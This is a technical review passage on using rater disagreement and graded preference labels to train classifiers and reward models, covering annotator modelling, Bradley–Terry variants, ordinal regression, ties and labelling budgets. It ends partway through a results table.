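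Ren and colleagues attribute the fall to sparse data. Some groups of raters never labelled any of the same tweets, so the average included predictions of how raters would label tweets quite unlike those they had seen. Averaging only over raters who had labelled similar tweets might therefore help. The text-only model also had an advantage because it had trained on the kind of label the test used.

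### How the test target decides the winner

Even without these complications, one model can predict individuals better than another but predict the majority worse. Suppose three of five raters call a comment toxic. A model that always sides with the majority gets 60% of the individual answers right and the majority label right every time. Another model gets each rater's answer right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Its five predictions produce the correct majority only 65% of the time, because a single mistake can reverse a three-to-two vote. On a comment that all five raters call toxic, it would get the majority right 94% of the time. The two tests are therefore most likely to rank models differently on items that divide people. Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes can reduce this effect.

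The right test depends on how the classifier will be used. A platform that must remove a comment or leave it up may care most about the majority label, while one that adapts its filter to each user needs to predict individual answers. Plank found in 2022 that most papers proposing new ways to learn from disagreement still tested them against single labels. Such tests can hide the main benefit of these methods.

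Researchers who do score disagreement can use several measures. One is entropy correlation, which shows whether a model is most uncertain about the items that divide people most. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses it in a study of how many raters soft labels need. The study draws 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 of the 100 raters per item and calculates what share of the full improvement over majority labels each number achieves. It calculates this separately for each measure, because enough raters for one purpose may be too few for another.

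Older studies show that modelling individual raters can also help when each test item has a single label. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. When it learned from the doctors' average opinion, it disagreed with a panel of specialists on 23.83% of test images. Using a separate output for each doctor reduced the disagreement to 21.86%, and learning how much weight to give each output reduced it to 20.58%. The team individually modelled only the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, and pooled the rest into one composite doctor.

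In the same study, training on finer grades reduced error even when the final decision was yes or no. For the question of whether the disease was at least moderate, a network trained on all five grades had an error of 9.92%, compared with 11.27% for one trained on only two grades.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reported less consistent results. For hate speech, giving the model a separate output for each rater raised the F1 score on majority labels from 57.3 to 59.5. For emotions in Reddit posts, this method beat majority-vote training on only two of six emotions with all 82 raters. Without the 29 raters who had fewer than 1,000 training labels, it did better on four of six, although the ranges of scores still overlapped. On almost every task, the spread of the model's predictions tracked actual disagreement among raters better than the usual measures of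 confidence did.

### Predicting individual raters with language models

Since then, researchers have begun to use large language models, which can take a person's earlier ratings as input. Learning with Disagreements, a competition that Leonardelli and colleagues ran in 2025, compared such systems with smaller models on four datasets. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won overall, for predicting both individual answers and distributions. The table shows the errors on individual answers. For irony and logical inference, the error is the share of wrong labels. For the two rating scales, it is the average distance from the true rating as a fraction of the scale's range.

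| Task and scale | Raters | Training labels per rater | Most common label | Sorensen and Choi | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 120 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 |
| Sarcasm, 6 points | 872 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 |
| Paraphrase, 11 points | 4 | 400 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Logical inference, 3 categories | 4 | 361 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

On irony, the winning system was the only one that did significantly better than always guessing the most common label, and it reduced the error by 9%. On sarcasm it reduced the error by 35%, with a quarter as many training labels per rater. A finer scale may help a model learn more about each rater, but these datasets differ in too many other ways to show this, such as the irony data covering nine languages.

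Sorensen and Choi trained a model with 12 billion parameters, first on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary, and then on each competition dataset. To predict a person's rating, the model received as many of that person's earlier ratings as would fit into a prompt of 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text). On average, 16 ratings fit for irony, 29 for sarcasm and inference, and 35 for paraphrases. For the rating scales, they submitted the median of the predicted distribution, because the competition scored predictions by absolute distance.

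They then tested the system with parts removed. With one earlier rating in the prompt instead of many, the error rose from 0.156 to 0.185 on sarcasm and from 0.119 to 0.216 on paraphrases. The model predicted paraphrase ratings much better with more of that rater's earlier ratings in the prompt, even though the prompt also named the rater and the model had already trained on that person's labels. Leaving out age, gender and other background information made no significant difference on three datasets and raised the error only slightly on irony, from 0.289 to 0.295.

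On the two large datasets, model size mattered less than training. A 27-billion-parameter version without either stage of extra training had an error of 0.312 on irony and 0.176 on sarcasm, worse than the trained 12-billion-parameter version. On the two small datasets, training on the task itself made no significant difference.

Long prompts take a lot of computing time, and predicting the irony test set took 23.5 hours on a single processor. A smaller BERT-based model from another team, twinhter, learned from pairs of texts and raters and ranked first at predicting individual raters' labels on both small datasets. In these datasets, the same four people labelled every item and explained their labels in writing. All the leading systems used these explanations, which most datasets lack.

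All three top-ranked teams predicted each rater's answer and then combined the answers into a distribution. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second overall this way, using ten examples per rater. But a team that ignored the raters' identities tied for first on the distribution of irony labels, with an error of 0.428 against Sorensen and Choi's 0.422. That team trained its model directly on the competition's error measure and averaged several models. A good soft-label model may therefore be enough for a developer who needs only the distribution.

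### New raters and unusual ones

Every rater in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined what happens with raters who were not in the training data. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on five datasets of judgements such as how offensive or polite a text is. Raters had given about 40 to 50 labels each in four of the datasets and 350 each in the fifth.

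Adding each rater's identification number to the input considerably improved predictions for raters in the training data. Adding their age, gender, race and education helped less, and made no substantial difference once the model had the number. Neither helped much with new raters. The background details had helped mainly with raters whose combination of details was unique, so the model was apparently using the details to identify individuals rather than to learn how groups such as older women tend to rate.

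Orlikowski and colleagues also compared texts on which raters mostly agreed with texts that divided them. Identification numbers brought the predicted distribution closer to the real one mainly on the divisive texts. The other texts left little room for improvement, much like the unanimous images in CIFAR-10H.

It is less clear how many labels a model needs from each person. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds no significant positive link between the number of labels a rater provided and how well models predict that rater. Models predict raters better when they agree more with others, and do worst on people with unpopular opinions. The study compares different people and did not vary the number of labels for the same person, so it doesn't show that one label is as good as thirty. Sorensen and Choi did vary that number, and found that models did clearly worse with a single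 example. Together, the two results suggest that the first few dozen labels matter most.

Which labels the model receives may matter more than how many. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted Reddit users' verdicts on other people's behaviour. Predictions were better with five of a user's earlier comments, chosen for similarity to the case, than with many or all of that user's posts.

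Methods that train separate weights for each person need more data. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains an add-on to a language model for each of four raters, using hundreds of labels from each, and notes that new raters with only a few labels remain a problem. A compromise is to model groups of similar raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters by how often they agree and trains one model per cluster. This approach was more accurate than both majority voting and training a model for each rater, and it required fewer resources than training a model for each rater.

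The evidence supports keeping every label when raters disagree on a substantial share of items. If raters are anonymous or label only a few items each, soft labels can capture the disagreement without rater-specific parameters. Modelling individuals makes sense when each person labels dozens of items, or hundreds if the model has separate weights for each person. The benefit is most likely to show in tests that score individual answers or their distribution. Guan and colleagues found an improvement on a single consensus label, but they had at least 1,000 images from each doctor they modelled.

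## Reward models trained on graded preferences

Suppose a rater compares two pairs of chatbot answers and marks answer A as "slightly better" in one pair and "significantly better" in the other. The plain Bradley–Terry loss, which most reward models use, treats both labels the same. Researchers have tried several ways to use the difference in strength, which make different assumptions about what a slight preference implies for the reward model's scores.

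### Two labels, five losses

Let d be the model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other one. The main losses are:

| Loss | Formula | "Slightly better" | "Significantly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | −log σ(d) | – | – |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 1 | m = 3 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(d) | m = 1 | m = 3 |
| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
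| Ordinal regression | −log [σ(b − d) − σ(a − d)] | a = 0.5, b = 1.5 | a = 3, no upper limit |

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of language models, introduced the margin. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference. The soft-label values come from *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gives them for a method by Gunter and colleagues. The same paper proposes ordinal regression, in which a and b are the thresholds on either side of a label. The thresholds in the table are made-up examples, because the model would learn the real ones during training.

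Suppose the model gives both pairs a score difference of 1. The table below shows each loss and its "push", meaning how fast the loss falls as d grows. Training moves the two scores apart when the push is positive and closer together when it is negative. The last column shows what happens if the model instead gives the "slightly better" pair a difference of 4.

| Loss | "Slightly better", d = 1 | "Significantly better", d = 1 | Push on "slightly better", d = 4 |
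|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | loss 0.31, push 0.27 | loss 0.31, push 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Margin | loss 0.69, push 0.50 | loss 2.13, push 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Scaled | loss 0.31, push 0.27 | loss 0.94, push 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Soft label | loss 0.56, push 0.02 | loss 0.36, push 0.22 | −0.23 |
| Ordinal regression | loss 1.41, push 0 | loss 2.13, push 0.88 | −0.89 |

With the margin, the loss on the "significantly better" pair falls to 0.31 only when the score difference reaches 4. Scaling has the same effect as putting that pair into the training data three times. Both losses push the scores apart less strongly when the preference is slight. But like plain Bradley–Terry, they keep falling as d grows, even for the "slightly better" pair, so neither loss encourages the model to keep that pair's scores close.

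Soft labels and ordinal regression keep the scores of two responses close when one is only slightly better. If d is the difference between the scores, the soft-label loss is lowest at d = 1.10 for "slightly better", where σ(d) = 0.75, and at d = 2.94 for "significantly better". With ordinal regression, the best difference for "slightly better" is 1, halfway between its thresholds. The strongest label has no upper threshold, so its loss reduces to −log σ(d − 3). This is the margin loss with a margin of 3, so ordinal regression and the margin loss differ only on weaker preferences.

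A developer has to choose the margins, weights or soft labels by hand, whereas ordinal regression learns its thresholds together with the scores. But if every training pair already falls between the right thresholds, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than one always lowers the loss, so both can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing the squared thresholds. In their symmetric version, "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" share the same thresholds with opposite signs, so a seven-point scale needs three threshold values instead of six.

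### What would 0.75 mean?

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use the soft-label loss, but they give its numbers a definite meaning. A label of 0.75 for "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer response A. They assume that each rater's label is right on average:

E[Z] = P(A preferred to B)

Here Z is the rater's label as a number between 0 and 1, and the right-hand side is the share of the population that prefers A. This condition is called marginal unbiasedness. Individual raters may be wrong, as long as their errors cancel out and the choice of scale doesn't introduce bias.

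If 80% of people prefer A, labels on three different scales could all satisfy the condition:

| Possible labels | What raters give | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 in 80% of cases, 0 in 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 in 60% of cases, 0.5 in 40% | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | always 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only the average label affects a model's expected loss, as with single labels drawn at random from a soft label. With unlimited data, all three scales would therefore lead to the same reward model. Labels on a finer scale contain less noise, which helps when data are limited.

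Liu and colleagues make this precise with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a set of possible models can fit pure chance. For n comparisons it is

(1/n) × E[ max over models of Σ ε_i × loss_i ]

where each ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability and loss_i is the model's loss on comparison i. If some model in the set can always produce losses that line up with these coin tosses, the set can probably fit accidents in the labels too. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

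The simplest case has one comparison and a model that can choose only between score differences of +1 and −1. The complexity is then half the gap between the two possible losses, or |2Z − 1| / 2. If 80% of people prefer A, the complexity is 0.5 with binary labels and averages 0.3 with either three or five levels, so a finer scale doesn't always reduce it further.

A finer scale can't increase the complexity if the coarser label is the finer one with extra randomness added. For example, a label of 0.8 might become a 1 with probability 80% and a 0 otherwise. For a fixed model, the added randomness cancels out on average. But the complexity formula takes the maximum over all models after the labels are known, and that maximum can come from a model that happens to fit the randomness. Liu and colleagues prove that any scale that meets their condition has a complexity no higher than that of binary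 labels and no lower than that of the exact population shares.

This condition is hard for real raters to meet, because a person who calls A "slightly better" is usually describing how the answers compare, not predicting how many people would prefer A. If everyone finds A slightly better, the population share is 100%, but the average label is 0.75. Now suppose 60% of people find A slightly better and 40% find B significantly better. With the soft labels above, the average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.47, so the model would score B higher even though most people prefer A. A developer may want this if strong preferences should count for more, but the target in the theory is the share of people who prefer A.

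Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters what share of the population each label represents. This gives the numbers a clear meaning, but raters must then estimate other people's opinions, when the developer may want the raters' own.

### Simulated labels

Liu and colleagues tested the theory with simulated raters who met the condition by design. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied the probability that one response in each pair was better. The team converted these probabilities to labels on scales of two, three and five levels, and used the labels to train two reward models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

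| Training labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Going from two levels to three gave at least two-thirds of the total gain for both models. This resembles the diminishing returns from extra points on a rating scale. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the scales differed by at most 0.5 percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs.

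When the large model gave A an 80% chance of being better, the binary label in this experiment favoured B in 20% of cases. Coarsening does not normally put binary labels at this disadvantage, because reducing an existing label of 0.8 to "A is better" never reverses the preference. The experiment therefore estimates the value of collecting finer labels, whereas Kagrecha and colleagues' Thai experiment measured the loss from coarsening existing ones. The large reward model also topped the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, so finer labels may have helped mainly by passing on more of what it had learned.

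### Tied comparisons

Plain Bradley–Terry has no outcome for a tie, so developers often drop pairs that raters cannot rank. With soft labels, a tie is a label of 0.5, and the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Liu and colleagues trained models on a fixed total of 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, so each added tie replaced a pair with a clear winner.

| Share of ties | RewardBench accuracy, Llama | RewardBench accuracy, Gemma | Log loss, Llama | Log loss, Gemma |
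|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The log loss compares the models' predictions with the large model's probabilities. Adding ties reduced it sharply, probably because they stopped the scores from drifting further apart. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed until every pair was a tie. With only ties to train on, the model could minimise its loss by giving every response the same score, which predicts 50% for every comparison and gives a log loss of 0.69. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, adding ties raised accuracy by between 0.4 and 1.7 points.

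These results suggest that ties mainly improve calibration. They also imply that ties that raters have already supplied are worth keeping, since replacing even half the decided pairs with ties reduced accuracy only slightly.

An older alternative, the Rao–Kupper model, predicts ties explicitly. It gives the chance that a rater prefers A as

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + λ e^(r_B))

where λ is at least 1 and larger values make ties more likely. If λ is 2 and the scores are equal, A, B and a tie each have a probability of one-third. Liu and colleagues object that developers have to tune λ, that five levels would need more such numbers, and that a reward model need not predict ties at all. But the Rao–Kupper model is the same as symmetric ordinal regression with three labels and thresholds at ±log λ. A developer can therefore learn λ from the data and extend the model to more levels by adding thresholds.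 Whether it is worth predicting ties still depends on the use of the scores.

### The first large test with human labels

The test in *Llama 2* used human labels with four strengths, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". Meta's team trained three reward models for helpfulness, one with no margin, one with margins of up to 1, and one with margins of up to 3. The weakest label had a margin of zero in both sets. The table shows how often each model agreed with the raters' choices.

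| Rater's label | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Margins helped most on the pairs that were already easiest, and the average gain was at most half a percentage point. The larger margins slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. Those pairs became more common as Meta's chat models improved, because raters more often had to choose between two good answers.

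The margins also split the scores into a high group and a low group. The team warned that this could matter in reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards. A slightly more accurate reward model is therefore not necessarily better for reinforcement learning.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Wang and colleagues tested whether rating two responses separately or comparing them directly produces better data for training a reward model. They collected comparisons for the pairs of responses in HelpSteer2, the dataset whose cleaning removed ratings that disagreed. Raters first rated each response on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid.

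The team again kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and took their rounded average. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those ratings were too far apart and the 22% whose rounded average was zero. For example, if two people found A slightly better and one found B slightly better, the average rounded to zero. The filtering left 7,118 pairs, of which 6,766 were for training.

The two kinds of feedback mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A five-point rating is too coarse to record every difference that people notice when comparing responses side by side.

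The team trained reward models with 70 billion parameters. A model that learned only to predict the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench. The table shows the scores of models trained on the preferences alone, or on the ratings and then the preferences.

| Loss on the preferences | Preferences only | Ratings, then preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
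| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Without the strength, the preferences produced a weaker model than the ratings did. Scaling the loss by the strength closed most of this gap, but adding the margin didn't help. Wang and colleagues argue that the margin penalises predictions that are already right. In the example with a score difference of 1, a "significantly better" pair has a margin loss of 2.13 even though the model has ranked the answers correctly. If the model ranks the pair the wrong way round by 3 points, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. Scaling therefore focuses training more on serious mistakes.

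They also suggest that scaling reduces the effect of labelling errors, since raters are more likely to pick the wrong response when the two are close in quality. This is plausible, but scaling would also triple the effect of the occasional wrong "much better" label.

Ratings and preferences seem to complement each other, but the effect is small. Training on the ratings and then on the preferences with the scaled loss scored 0.7 points higher than training on the ratings alone. Replacing the collected preferences with pairs derived from the ratings gave a score of 92.9%, so a second round of training was not enough to produce the gain. Reversing the order, with preferences first, gave only 92.2%.

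The 0.7-point difference calls for caution for two reasons. The team chose learning rates and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) partly by their RewardBench scores, which can make chance differences look like gains. They also found that 42 of their prompts shared at least one seven-word sequence with a RewardBench prompt. After they removed these prompts, the combined model scored 93.3%, but they did not report a score for the ratings-only model after the same removal.

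Discarding disagreement among raters also raised the scores. The model scored 92.7% when the pairs on which raters differed widely were put back, and 92.3% when all the raters' answers were included. This is weak evidence against keeping every answer, because RewardBench has a single correct choice for each pair and does not measure how well a model predicts disagreement.

It is also unclear how much the choice of loss matters for the final language model. The 2025 conference version of *HelpSteer2-Preference* adapted the three losses to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, models trained with the plain, margin and scaled losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of about three points either way. By contrast, models trained with two reinforcement-learning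 algorithms that used the same reward model scored 58.6 and 85.0.

Training on ratings also makes it easier to filter responses, an advantage that accuracy does not measure. The model trained on ratings predicts helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The best Bradley–Terry model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, a range with no such fixed cut-off.

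### Learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether learned thresholds work better than margins, weights and soft labels chosen by hand. They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3, and evaluated them on the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench, which gave 12 comparisons.

Besides the symmetric and asymmetric versions of ordinal regression, they tried an "all-threshold" loss. It adds up a penalty for every threshold, so an error that crosses three thresholds gets a larger penalty than an error that crosses one. The averages below are calculated from their individual scores.

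| Method | RewardBench, average of six | RM-Bench, average of six | Times best out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ordinal regression | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |
| Asymmetric ordinal regression | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |

Symmetric ordinal regression did best overall, but not in every case. On HelpSteer2, its RewardBench score was 4.1 points above the best hand-chosen method with the Llama language model, but 3.9 points below soft labels with Zephyr.

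The asymmetric version's poor results are hard to explain. It differs from the symmetric one by only three numbers in a model with billions of parameters, so ordinary overfitting seems unlikely to have caused a gap of more than three points. Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed, so chance accounts for an unknown part of the differences between methods.

In one robustness test, the researchers randomly moved some of the training labels up or down by one level, which blurs the strength of a preference but never reverses it. On RewardBench, the model scored 84.3% with clean labels, 80.8% with three-quarters of the labels moved, and 84.6% with all of them moved. More noise is unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of two or three points between single runs may well be due to chance. The result also suggests that the exact strength of each preference contributes little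 to this kind of score.

The team compared ordinal regression with plain Bradley–Terry in only one setting, Llama trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the ordinal model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, 35% fewer than the plain model's 433. On the pairs each model got wrong, the two scores differed by an average of 0.50 for the ordinal model and 3.83 for the plain one, which the team describes as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors.

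Rescaling all of a model's scores changes the size of its errors but not their number. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores in a narrow range. In a run on HelpSteer3, they settled at about 0 to 2 for preferred responses and −1 to −2 for rejected ones. The plain loss does not limit the range of scores in this way. If the plain model's score differences were also about 7.6 times as large on the pairs it ranked correctly, scale alone would explain all of the 87%. Afsharrad and colleagues do not report the score differences on those pairs.

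Long training may have added to the problem. They trained for up to eight passes through the data and selected checkpoints mainly by accuracy, which does not depend on the scale of the scores. Wang and colleagues had found that Bradley–Terry models overfitted after one pass through their HelpSteer2 preferences.

The size of the errors has some meaning, since a score difference of 3.83 corresponds to 98% confidence in the wrong response, compared with 62% for a difference of 0.50. Such confident mistakes could harm reinforcement learning on the raw scores. But a developer could reduce this overconfidence without graded labels by dividing the plain model's scores by a constant chosen on held-out comparisons. The useful comparison would be between the two models after that correction.

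### Predicting the strength itself

If graded labels teach a model how strong a preference is, the model should be able to predict the label for a new pair. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their symmetric model chose the correct label out of seven for about 55% of validation pairs and was within one level for 85%. On a separate test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%.

The validation pairs come from HelpSteer3 and the test pairs from HelpSteer2, so the gap between these numbers does not directly measure overfitting. However, the model tested on HelpSteer2 predicted 60.2% of its training labels exactly, twice its rate on the test set. Much of what it learned about the strength of the training preferences did not carry over to new pairs.

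The HelpSteer2 test set has 448 pairs, and Wang and colleagues' validation set has 352 after they dropped the pairs with an average of zero. If these are the same pairs, about 21% of the test labels are zero, and a model that always answered "about equal" would be exactly right that often. In the full dataset, the same answer would be within one level for about 55% of pairs. The ordinal model beats this rough baseline by about 8 points on exact labels and 17 points within one level, so it predicts preference strength, but not precisely.

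Afsharrad and colleagues also took models trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses and fitted thresholds to them after training. These models predicted the exact level for 11% to 16% of the test pairs and came within one level for 37% to 49%. They conclude that the thresholds have to be learned together with the scores. But always answering "about equal" would beat all of these models on both measures. Well-fitted thresholds should at least match that constant answer even if the scores were useless, so the comparison is too weak to support the conclusion.

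### Larger models and larger datasets

A reward model uses ratings only as training targets, whereas a learned aggregator also uses people's ratings of every new item. More training data helps an aggregator exploit a finer scale. For reward models, under Liu and colleagues' condition, every scale leads to the same model given enough data, so the advantage of finer labels should shrink as the dataset grows. Their theorem holds for models of any capacity, but it does not show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with capacity.

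More data does not make up for converting every "slightly better" into "better". When all raters find A slightly better than B, the binary labels are unanimous, and the binary loss keeps pushing the two scores apart however many labels there are. Graded labels could therefore still improve calibration in a very large dataset, even if they no longer improved the ranking.

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished after scaling, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This fits the idea that the benefit shrinks with scale, but it doesn't show whether the cause was more data, larger models or better responses.

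*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of model size. Its reward model predicts a probability for each score from 1 to 9, and training raises the chance that the preferred response gets the higher score. Training on comparisons alone pushes preferred responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, so the predicted distribution doesn't show how people would rate a response. The researchers therefore added quality labels, which concentrate the predicted probability on scores of 1 to 3 for bad responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 7 to 9 for good ones. They trained four sizes of the same language model with and without these labels. The results are averages over four benchmarks.

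| Parameters | Comparisons only | With quality labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 70.4% | 70.3% | −0.1 |
| 14 billion | 72.6% | 72.3% | −0.3 |
| 32 billion | 74.2% | 73.9% | −0.3 |
| 72 billion | 73.1% | 73.8% | +0.7 |

Only the largest model improved on average. Its capacity might explain this, but it may also have had more room to improve, since without the labels it had done worse than the model with 32 billion parameters. At every model size, the labels raised scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points on tasks with checkable answers but lowered them by 0.2 to 2.4 points on RewardBench. An AI system produced most of the quality labels, with simple manual corrections, and the researchers suspect that errors in the labels caused the losses.

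In the same work, quality labels helped more when the training set was larger. The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,000 role-playing conversations with quality labels, and using the labels raised the average score from 64.3% to 65.4%. After they added an equal amount of general data without quality labels, using the labels raised the score from 68.1% to 70.2%. The added data had a similar effect with a Bradley–Terry model in which each pair was weighted by its gap in quality, where the gain over the plain loss rose from 0.7 to 1.6 points. These results run against the expectation that more data makes finer labels less useful. But the added data also covered different topics, so size was not the only change.

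None of these studies isolates the effect of model capacity. Liu and colleagues' two models came from different families, and Afsharrad and colleagues' three were all about the same size. A direct test would train several sizes of one model on the same human comparisons, once with the graded labels and once with their binary version, and repeat each run with different random seeds. Repeating this with different numbers of comparisons would separate the effect of capacity from that of the amount of data.

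## The value of finer feedback for a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget must divide it among more items, more raters per item and more detailed answers. A method that works better on the same items may therefore still be a poor use of the money. This depends largely on the cost of another item.

### Dividing up $12,000

Suppose a developer has $12,000 to train a model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot answer. Suppose also that each answer worth rating costs $2 to obtain, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down costs $1, and a five-point rating costs $1.20 because it takes slightly longer.

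By the earlier rough rule for weighted sums, the model's error is proportional to the residual variance divided by the number of items. Part of this variance, assumed here to be 0.25, comes from differences between answers that the model cannot predict from their text. The rest comes from differences between raters, and averaging over more raters shrinks it. If exact ratings of one answer have a variance of 1, a single rating on a two-point scale contributes about 1.57 and one on a five-point scale about 1.09, because those scales keep 64% and 92% of the information about the mean of a normal distribution.

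The table compares four ways to spend the budget, first when each answer costs $2 and then when answers are free, for example because the developer already has them in its logs. Errors are relative to the first row.

| Ratings of each answer | Number of answers at $2 each | Error | Number of free answers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, on two points | 4,000 | 100 | 12,000 | 100 |
| One, on five points | 3,750 | 78 | 10,000 | 88 |
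| Four, on two points | 2,000 | 71 | 3,000 | 141 |
| Four, on five points | 1,765 | 65 | 2,500 | 138 |

Finer ratings are worth their price in both cases. With one rater per answer, they would still be the better buy at prices up to about $1.36 if answers are free, and about $2.09 if each answer costs $2. Extra raters per answer help only when answers cost money. If answers are free, the developer should spend the money on rating new answers instead.

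Minimising the error for a given budget yields a general rule:

best number of raters = √( (cost of an item / cost of a rating) × (variance between raters / unpredictable variance between items) )

If each answer costs $2, the formula gives about 3.5 raters per item on the two-point scale and 2.7 on the five-point scale, so finer answers partly replace extra raters. If items are free, the formula gives zero, which in practice means one rater per item.

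The rule assumes that the developer averages the ratings. Extra raters per item are less worthwhile if the developer takes a majority vote instead. In Cheng and colleagues' nine-rater example, a developer with a budget of 9,000 labels could collect one label on each of 9,000 items or nine on each of 1,000. If the developer keeps only the majority labels, the second option has 2.7 times the variance of the first.

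Some uses need several raters per item, whatever the items cost. Testing how well a model predicts the spread of opinion on each item requires them because a single rating can't show that spread. Repeated ratings can also protect a classifier whose form doesn't suit the way people label. A learned aggregator needs them too, and the cost of its training ratings is worthwhile only when spread over thousands of items.

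### Ranking preferences by strength

Labels from several people on the same comparison can also indicate how strong the preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares this signal with how strong raters said their preference was and with how long they took to answer. The method uses only the order of the strengths, whereas the losses for graded preferences described earlier need a number or a threshold for each label.

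The method first sorts comparisons into groups within which strengths are comparable, such as one rater's answers. It ranks each group from the strongest preference to the weakest and adds an imaginary comparison with a score difference of zero at the bottom. The reward model then learns scores that make this ranking likely. For two comparisons with score differences d₁ (the stronger preference) and d₂, the probability of the ranking is

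e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)

If the model's differences are 2 and 0.5, the loss is 0.78. If they are swapped, the loss is 1.93, although the model still picks the right response in both comparisons. The plain Bradley–Terry loss would be the same either way. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank in simulations with 50 training comparisons. Simulated raters answered faster when their preference was stronger, but some groups of raters were much faster than others. ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry baseline with 61% to 83% of the data, needing the most when response times were noisiest. With all 50 comparisons and the noisiest times, it chose the right item 77.7% of the time, against 76.3% for the baseline. Shuffling the response times lowered its accuracy to 67.2%,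 so training on a wrong order of preference strengths was worse than using no order at all.

The simulated times were informative by design. The team also tested real labels from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,500 pairs of chatbot responses. Four people had compared each pair and said whether their preference was clear or slight. The team trained reward models with 8 billion parameters, labeling each pair with the preference of one randomly chosen person. They scored the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark unrelated to the training data. The results are averages over 30 runs, with 95% confidence intervals of one to two points either way.

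| Share of training pairs | Bradley–Terry | Stated strength | Agreement between raters | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.2% | 31.1% | 30.0% | 29.6% |
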